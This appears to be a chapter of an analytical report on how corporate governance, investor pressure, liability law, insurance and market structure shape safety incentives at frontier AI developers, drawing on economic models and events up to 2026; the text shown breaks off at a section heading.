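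Microsoft's managers are more exposed to stock market pressure than Mark Zuckerberg, who cannot lose his job over a bad quarter. But most of Zuckerberg's fortune is in Meta shares, and Meta pays many of its engineers partly in shares.

### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the best-known account of how companies tend to shed social commitments under market pressure, which it calls amoral drift. The process begins with a company that gives up some profit to do something decent and has many small shareholders who approve.

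Suppose a company has a million shareholders who each own one share worth $100. A bidder sees that the company would earn more if it abandoned its ethical limits, and offers $110 a share. Each shareholder dislikes the harm this would do and would give up $30 to prevent it, so they would refuse the offer if they decided together.

But each shareholder decides alone. She gains $10 by selling, and her one share has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether the bid succeeds. If she counts the harm only to the extent that her own decision causes it, the harm amounts to about three thousandths of a cent, far less than the $10. So she sells, the others do the same, and the bidder takes over the company even though none of them wanted it to.

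Directors can foresee such a bid, and if they want to keep their jobs, they will drop the scruples themselves. This raises the share price and leaves a bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that directors' mistaken ideas about their legal duties can have the same effect even without a bidder.

The takeover part of this theory fits frontier AI badly. Nobody can buy Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic unless the founders who hold the votes agree, or OpenAI unless its Foundation agrees. Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection, but they are so large that it is hard to imagine who could pay for them. The remaining parts of the theory are the directors' mistaken belief about their duties and the company's need for a high share price when it pays staff or raises money.

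Hart and Zingales also discuss three ways a founder could prevent the drift: writing the commitment into the charter, keeping shares with extra votes, or giving control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried versions of all three, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people.

### Superstakeholders and the dismissal of Sam Altman

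The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers or partners who have a large stake in a startup's future profits and the power to press for them. A startup cannot pay for scarce skills and computing power entirely in cash, so it pays partly in shares, which gives these people their stake. An engineer on a plain salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, while one with shares may favour a gamble that could make them rich. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, an engineer with shares can also cripple the company by leaving.

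On 17 November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving details, that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The directors had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit, so they were formally well protected from investor pressure.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors considered writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, said it would hire Altman and promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned five days after he was dismissed, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

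The employees had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and buyers were pulling out. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

But the chapter presents its account as speculation, and the letter does not prove that employees signed for financial reasons. Many of them liked Altman, and the board had removed him without an explanation they could judge. Either reason might have led an employee with no shares to sign.

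The dispute was also probably not about safety. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because their relationship had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board was entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

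Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a more complicated account in May 2024. She said Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it hard for the directors to know how well those processes worked. If so, the loss of trust was partly about safety, even though no particular model was in dispute. OpenAI commissioned the review and did not publish it in full, so outsiders cannot determine whether she is right.

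The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff and a large partner can overrule a board with full legal authority. But nobody had asked them to choose between a safe delay and a profitable release, so it gives little reason to think they will use that power against safety.

Employees have sometimes used their scarcity to push companies toward more responsible practices. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then often become interested in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this "a cool dynamic" but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job.

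Anthropic's employees now have more to lose than OpenAI's had in 2023. NPR reported that about 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion in total when the company listed. That is an average of nearly $44 million each, or much less if the estimate includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

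The listing could also weaken employees' interest in fast growth. Staff at a private company may have to wait years to sell their shares, and a failed funding round can wipe out the shares' value before then. Staff at a listed company can sell gradually and move the money into safer investments. Someone who has already made $10 million this way can object to a release, or resign over it, without risking their financial security.

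*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests tying pay to safety. A company could promise its staff shares after three years, with more if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. A board that had itself drifted toward profit might judge the results too generously, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, instead. A harder problem is that a researcher's work today might contribute to a disaster in ten years, long after the researcher has collected the shares, and few recruits would agree to wait that long for them.

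The chapter also considers paying staff in cash, with money borrowed on unusual terms. The company would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned their mission, which would shrink the other shareholders' stakes. Some wealthy people might accept such terms for a good cause, but they are unlikely to lend the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier lab needs.

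### Giving in to investors for good reasons

Putting better people on the board may not solve the problem. Weiss's most useful argument is that even directors who care only about society may give in to an investor, and may be right to do so.

He imagines a startup that is about to run out of money. Its directors want whatever is best for society. They could add a safety feature that would make the product 10 units more valuable to society but somewhat less profitable. Its investor threatens to let the company close, an outcome with a value of zero, unless it releases the product immediately. The directors' decision depends on how good or bad the product is without the feature.

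| Value without the feature | Value with it | Directors' choice if left alone | Directors' choice under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors release a less safe product than they could have made, because the alternative is no product at all. An outsider could not easily distinguish them from directors who had given up safety for money. Only directors who refused any avoidable risk would resist the threat, and they would deprive society of a product that does more good than harm.

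The example assumes that the directors know these values. In practice, they may underestimate the danger or overestimate how much good their company does by surviving. Anyone who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to believe that it must stay in business to make AI safe, although Weiss's directors own none.

In Weiss's account, a cloud supplier can also have this informal control because the startup needs its chips, as can a famous founder because staff and investors might follow if he left. An independent director with no financial interest may still judge risk badly, since he or she may know less about the technology than the founder and so miss a danger or block a harmless product.

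Weiss therefore advises governments against treating structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic as safeguards in themselves, or requiring every AI startup to copy them. An unusual structure could put off the investors and engineers that a lesser-known startup needs. He suggests that professional overseers might one day serve several startups at once, at less cost to each than setting up its own trust. But he argues that regulators should first find out how power is really distributed in a company, and especially whose loss would hurt it most. In a summary of his argument for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he adds that these structures may work better to advertise a startup's commitment to safety than to enforce it.

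His example also implies that cash reserves help safety, because directors can defy an investor whose money the company does not need. If so, Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale should have made it easier for the company to wait.

### Does a stock market listing make a company safer?

Altman thinks the opposite. Mint reported that he said at OpenAI's 2026 developer conference that the company would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. He argued that listing while those models were changing so fast could push OpenAI to put investors' expectations before safety. He had other reasons to wait. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called his earlier remarks on the subject "a cheeky dig at his arch-rival".

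A private company sets a price for its shares only when it raises money or lets staff sell, so a bad quarter between funding rounds can pass with little notice. A listed company's share price changes every day, and every employee can look it up.

OpenAI still faces pressure from investors even though it has stayed private. Mint reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. People who buy at that price expect enormous growth. They also cannot easily sell if they are disappointed, which gives them more reason to complain to management.

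On the day Anthropic listed, by contrast, Amodei said the company would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He also said the listing had strengthened the company's finances and its resolve.

Anthropic was more guarded in the prospectus, warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious companies. thezvi read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) had drawn the same conclusion from Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development. Letting in evaluators was the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone. The others needed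 agreement among companies, for which the American government would have to waive antitrust law, and then among countries.

The promise and the warning are compatible as long as Anthropic can make a model safe in the time competition allows. If it takes a year longer, Anthropic will have to break the promise or fall behind its competitors, and the shareholders of a listed company would see it fall behind.

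Anthropic's conduct so far does not show that listing made it less cautious. It weakened its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, nine months before it listed. It had previously committed to stop training a model above a certain level of capability unless it could be sure that the model would be safe. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

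In the same year, while still private, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its safety work. The shares rose about 7% that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which required some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore does not prove that investors liked the delay, though they evidently did not panic.

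According to the same post, Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company had therefore made at least part of the decision before it had any public shareholders. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before the listing. Pausing the training of a future model for six weeks does not reduce current sales, so shareholders have yet to see Anthropic give up a large sum for safety.

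Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* that listing AI companies on the stock market could improve safety. Ordinary people's savings and pensions will depend on these companies, and an accident or a lawsuit could wipe out much of the companies' value. Investors would then have a reason to demand better safety practices from the companies and regulation from politicians, who have so far heard little public demand for it.

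Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability and loss of customers' trust among the ways a safety failure could hurt shareholders. It also advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. An investor who follows both pieces of advice wants enough safety to protect the company, which may be less than the public needs. The share price reflects harm to other people only if the company is likely to pay for it. It is no guide to the worst case because, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

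Disclosure also has limits. Anthropic's prospectus contained more than 90 pages of risks, including the possible extinction of humanity, but investors still paid more than the company had first asked. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Such warnings inform investors, but John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that approved disclosures would also limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck.

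Zhang therefore wants more than warnings, and her model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and, at many listed companies, an independent auditor to check them. Zhang would extend these requirements to the controls that matter most for AI safety, with regular outside audits and regulators examining any serious weakness.

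An AI safety auditor would need an agreed standard for adequate control of a model, and accountants had far longer to develop theirs. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts before the company collapsed, and Congress responded partly by creating a board to supervise auditors. Safety auditors paid by AI developers would need similar supervision. If audits were required only of listed companies, the rule would cover Anthropic, but OpenAI could avoid it by staying private.

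Even a modest audit could verify some claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, or will see when training starts. An auditor could check both dates. According to Zhang, Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access as its employees, so they might already be able to check the dates.

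## Does economic theory predict that smaller firms take more risk?

Investor pressure is one reason to expect a lab short of cash to hurry. Economists have suggested others, some of which apply to large companies instead. The best-known argument that small firms take more risk is that they have less to lose in court. Liability law encourages care by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has.

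### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, so that no court can make it pay in full. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a party in this position will take too few precautions, and may take up a dangerous activity that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. For example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

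Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so for society the precaution is well worth its cost.

Suppose a $300 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution cuts its expected liability from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it. A company with $1 trillion in assets would have to pay for all the harm, so the precaution cuts its expected liability by $1 billion and is worth buying.

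The poorer company may also release a model that it should abandon. If the model would earn $500 million, releasing it looks profitable even without the precaution, because the company's expected liability is only $200 million, while the expected loss to society is $2 billion.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because a careful company is not liable. The table compares the two rules, assuming a court would consider the $300 million precaution reasonable care.

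| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Only under negligence |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

A company needs more than $30 billion to find the precaution worthwhile under strict liability, but only $15 billion under negligence. However, a negligence rule works this well only if companies know what courts will count as reasonable care, and frontier models have no settled standard.

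Shavell also treats care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when care costs money, as most safety testing does, strict liability produces more care than negligence. The distinction matters because a company facing ruin would partly be spending money that its victims would otherwise collect. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this could in theory even lead a poor injurer to take too much care, but that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. In the example here, it only lowers the $30 billion threshold to $29.7 billion, and negligence still works better.

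Once a company's assets cover the harm, extra wealth doesn't change its incentive to take precautions. In the table, a company with $100 billion behaves like one with $1 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments exceeded $100 billion in mid-2026, so on this argument it had as much reason to buy the precaution as Alphabet. Thinking Machines Lab, with the $2 billion it had raised by July 2025, would have had a fiftieth as much reason. The judgment-proof problem therefore distinguishes early-stage startups from other companies much more clearly than it distinguishes independent labs from large technology firms.

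Anthropic would have less money to compensate the victims of a disaster than its cash and market value suggest, though. If it went bankrupt, the victims would have to share its assets with its chip and server suppliers, to whom it has promised far more than it holds in cash. Most of its market value reflects expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out.

For a large enough harm, every company is judgment-proof. If the harm were $20 trillion, cutting its probability from 2% to 1% would be worth $200 billion to society. The trillion-dollar company would pay at most $10 billion for this reduction, and the company with $10 billion would pay at most $100 million. Neither would buy a precaution costing $50 billion, although it would prevent expected harm worth four times its cost. The richer company would still pay a hundred times more for safety than the poorer one, but liability would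 leave both far too careless, and no court would be left to award damages if a model killed everyone.

### Companies with profits to protect

Large technology firms also differ from startups because they already have profitable products. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic account of why this might make them slower to innovate. A monopolist that fears no competitor gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

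Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist threatened by a new competitor has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. Both arguments can apply to the same company at different times.

Suppose a search company earns $10 billion a year and would earn $12 billion if it also sold a chatbot. If a newcomer sold the chatbot instead, the newcomer would earn $5 billion and the search company's profit would fall to $4 billion. While no newcomer is in sight, the search company gains only $2 billion a year from the chatbot and can take its time. Once a newcomer gets close, the search company has $8 billion a year at stake, the difference between $12 billion and $4 billion. The newcomer has only $5 billion at stake, so the search company has more reason to hurry.

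Google was cautious before ChatGPT appeared and hasty afterward, which fits this pattern. But one example does not prove the theory, and economists have found several exceptions to it.

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that research produces inventions predictably. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that if success is uncertain and the new product would make the old one worthless, the established company invests less than its challenger, as Arrow would expect. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out, however, that Arrow's result concerned cheaper ways of making an existing product. If a new product is better than the old one, a monopolist that would sell both can have more reason to innovate than a separate company selling only the new one.

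Salant's (1982) *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* makes an objection that matters more for AI, which is that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the winner being unable to sell its patent. If the winner can sell it, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, because the established company does better by buying the invention than by outspending the inventor. Google and Amazon are in a similar position with Anthropic. As its shareholders and resellers, they profit from Claude's success even when it beats their own models, so they have less reason to race Anthropic than to race a company they had no stake in.

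These models predict how hard a company will try to be first, but none of them includes safety. The conclusion that a company in a hurry will test its products less requires a further assumption.

### Races in which less safety means more speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built that assumption into a model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

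A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1, it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a competitor is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they choose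 complete safety.

Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or when they dislike each other more. It rises with *μ*, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when capability varies widely. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
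| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know their own capability or each other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its own safety to stay ahead if another team is close behind.

Both results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners here and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

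Teams in the model differ in capability, not size. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. A weaker team could be a startup with few chips or a large technology firm whose models have fallen behind. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a startup two years ahead would be safer than a large firm two weeks ahead.

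Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should build trust, work on joint projects or merge. Mergers would reduce the number of competitors but would also concentrate control of the technology, a drawback that the model leaves out. The model's result about knowledge covers only what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it is not a general argument against asking developers to publish more. Rules that let teams check each other's precautions, which the model does not include, could make it easier for all of them to slow down.

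Frontier AI also differs from this race because it has no single finish line. Developers have released models every few months, often close behind one another, and each can learn from the others' accidents. The race model fits best if one company could gain a decisive advantage by being first. Even without a decisive advantage, a lead can be valuable enough to tempt a company to take fewer safety precautions.

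### A model supplier and its customers

Many companies pay to use frontier models rather than build them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how much a supplier will spend on safety when it sells a model to several businesses that compete with each other. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The paper covers everyday failures of this kind and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

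In the basic model, the agencies bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each agency separately over the fee. After that, the agencies can pay for further safety training of their own. Although the supplier is not liable, it has a reason to invest because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

But the supplier may invest too little in safety, because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that better training would cost the supplier $7 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. The industry would gain $3 million overall. If the supplier and each agency split the saving equally, however, the supplier would collect only $5 million, so it would not do the training. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more, but each bargains alone and would be paying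 for a safer model that its competitors could use too.

With twenty agencies, the supplier would collect $10 million and do the training. In Tsoy's model, too, a supplier with more customers invests more in safety, because the same work benefits all of them. A small developer with few customers therefore has less reason to invest than a supplier that sells widely, whether that supplier is an independent lab or a large technology firm.

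Tsoy finds that a supplier also invests more if its customers pay a fixed subscription than if they pay for each use. A charge per use makes each sale more expensive for the agency, which then sells less, so the agency loses more than the supplier gains. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from usage fees in early 2026, and this pricing weakens its incentive to invest.

The agencies themselves, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete and a safer chatbot helps one agency take customers from another. This does not mean they spend too much for the public, since profit leaves out harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for.

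Tsoy's argument suggests that a large technology firm has an advantage when it uses its own models, although Tsoy does not compare suppliers by size. When Google puts Gemini into its search engine, it does not have to share the benefit of a safer model with another business. The advantage applies only to faults that annoy Google's users or cost it money. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon may do neither until after the harm is done.

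An extension of the model makes the supplier liable as well. If a law merely moves existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, safety does not change, because the supplier raises its fees to match. This result holds only if everyone can pay damages. If the agencies were startups with almost no assets, moving liability to a richer supplier would give the supplier an incentive for safety that the agencies lacked. Tsoy and Shavell therefore differ on whom to hold liable, and Shavell's answer is the safer guide when the harm could bankrupt a customer.

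### Evidence from other industries

No AI accident has yet been large enough to test these theories, but other industries offer some evidence on judgment-proof firms. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), examines whether American companies avoided liability by leaving dangerous work to small corporations. It looks at diseases that appear decades after a worker's exposure to a harmful substance, by which time a small company may have closed.

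Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small firms grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to substances that cause cancer. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

This study counts firms rather than accidents, so it does not show that the small firms were less careful. Hazardous industries may also have changed in other ways during those years. But the study suggests that while being small may lead a firm to take risks, a firm may also be small because its work is risky and a larger company does not want to be liable for it.

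Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) provide stronger evidence about behaviour in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is not liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The ruling gave parent companies new protection in parts of the country where lower courts had been tougher on them, and changed little elsewhere.

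Akey and Appel compared reported toxic emissions from plants in these two groups before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The plants did not seem to be producing more, but they were investing less in equipment to reduce pollution. Because the comparison plants faced the same economy and national rules, this is fairly good evidence that the change in liability caused the increase.

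The study shows why a company's size can be misleading. A plant owned by a large company may still behave like a judgment-proof firm if the courts cannot reach the parent's assets. The same could happen if a large technology firm placed its riskiest models in a separate subsidiary. SpaceX's wealth, for example, would make xAI more careful only to the extent that SpaceX expected to pay for harm caused by xAI's models.

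Shareholders have similar protection. As investors, Amazon and Google can lose the money they put into Anthropic but do not have to compensate people it harms. They might still be liable for something they did themselves, such as selling a faulty service. A partnership between a large company and a lab can therefore combine the large company's money with the lab's more limited liability, although avoiding liability need not be the reason for it.

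The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Chemical companies had dealt with clean-up law for nearly two decades by 1998 and could estimate what a spill would cost them. AI developers know much less about what courts will make them pay for, and a company that expects never to be sued will not respond much to a change in who is liable. The 5% to 9% increase was also in routine pollution, and liability may affect the chance of a rare disaster differently.

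### Making developers buy insurance

One solution is to require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. A judgment-proof company has little reason to do so voluntarily. If the company with $10 billion bought cover for the full $100 billion, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

If a law required the smaller company to buy full cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $2 billion without the $300 million precaution and $1 billion with it. The company would then save $1 billion by taking the precaution, just as the trillion-dollar company does. But it would also have to spend $1.3 billion on safety and insurance before releasing the model, so it would abandon a model that would earn only $500 million.

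This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured company would save nothing by spending the $300 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot judge how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would if it had no insurance and its own $200 million were at risk.

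An insurer could check fairly easily whether a developer has installed a particular security system, but would find it harder to judge whether the developer tested a model thoroughly or whether managers listened when the safety team objected to a release. Outside audits could help both insurers and shareholders judge these things.

Compulsory insurance could also keep out companies that ought to be in the market. An early-stage startup with $2 billion would struggle to spend $1.3 billion before earning anything. Shavell considers this less of a problem for firms than for individuals, because a firm can borrow against its expected profits. If nobody will lend a startup enough to cover the expected harm, perhaps it should not release the model, but lenders may also refuse because they cannot tell a good startup from a bad one.

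The alternative is to let only companies with a minimum amount of assets do the dangerous work. In the worked example, a minimum just above $30 billion would be enough, because every company above it would choose to take the precaution without being required to. Shavell shows more generally that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm. A minimum is still a crude rule, because it excludes companies with too few assets that would have been careful. Shavell finds that insurance works better if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but a minimum may work better if they cannot.

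In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Cristian Trout (2025) argues for compulsory insurance in frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He argues that insurers can do more than set premiums. In other industries they have enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation.

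Trout acknowledges that insurers have also failed, some by charging too little to win business and some by helping customers avoid liability through box-ticking or hiding information. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He thinks insurance is most likely to do so for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers already punish a company for selling them a faulty product.

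His preferred law would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. It would encourage the creation of one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A single insurer would not have to undercut competitors, and the developers that owned it would pay for one another's accidents. The law would also forbid a developer from relying solely on its own insurance subsidiary, because the loss would then stay within the same group of companies.

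This proposal targets the companies with the most assets, but under the judgment-proof argument, the poorest firms would need insurance most. Trout's choice makes sense if only the major developers can build models capable of causing a catastrophe. It would leave a gap in coverage if a startup's cheaper model could also cause one.

The hardest problem is the size of the potential losses. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 cost insurers roughly $100 billion in today's money, more than any other single disaster, and the loss was spread over many companies. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. In 2024 this arrangement could provide about $16 billion, with contributions from more than 90 reactors. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to share the cost, and they use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several of them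 at once.

An insurer that owes more than it has is judgment-proof too. Shavell discusses two remedies that do not depend on anyone being able to pay damages. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose, and safety regulation can require a precaution before the dangerous activity begins. Regulation would make both the $10 billion company and the trillion-dollar company spend the $300 million, if the regulator knew which precaution to require.

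## Do startups and large firms differ in their safety record?

Economic theory offers reasons to suspect carelessness in either kind of company, since a startup has little to lose and a large firm may see its profits threatened by a newcomer. The actual record is short, consisting mainly of two sets of ratings and the events of 2026, when several developers had to choose between safety and an earlier release.

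### Two sets of ratings

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven AI researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for AI that might escape human control, governance, and openness. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.

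The reviewers worked from evidence on 37 indicators, some of it from a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Their letter grades convert to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored only the text of the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework could score from 0% on a criterion, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

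The table groups both sets of scores by kind of company. A dash means that the raters did not score that company.

| Company | Kind | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | SaferAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Large technology firm | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | Large technology firm | 1.32 | 21% |
| Alibaba | Large technology firm | 0.87 | – |
| Microsoft | Large technology firm | – | 18% |
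| Amazon | Large technology firm | – | 18% |
| Nvidia (chips) | Large technology firm | – | 16% |
| Naver (South Korean search engine) | Large technology firm | – | 10% |
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 2.28 | 33% |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | 0.88 | – |
| xAI | Independent lab until 2026 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Independent lab, with reservations | 0.47 | – |
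| Mistral | Independent lab | 0.33 | – |
| Cohere (Canadian, sells to businesses) | Independent lab | – | 8% |
| Magic (American, coding models) | Early-stage startup | – | 11% |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi technology group) | Hard to classify | – | 24% |

No company scored well. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The median score on SaferAI's scale was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would still score only 54%.

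The lowest grades were for preparing to control much more capable AI, where Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a D+. Some reviewers described both companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Some also consider this the most dangerous goal in the field. According to thezvi, it is central to the prospectus of Anthropic, the company with the best overall grade. Anthropic wrote there that it would lose to its competitors if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement.

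### Comparing the two groups

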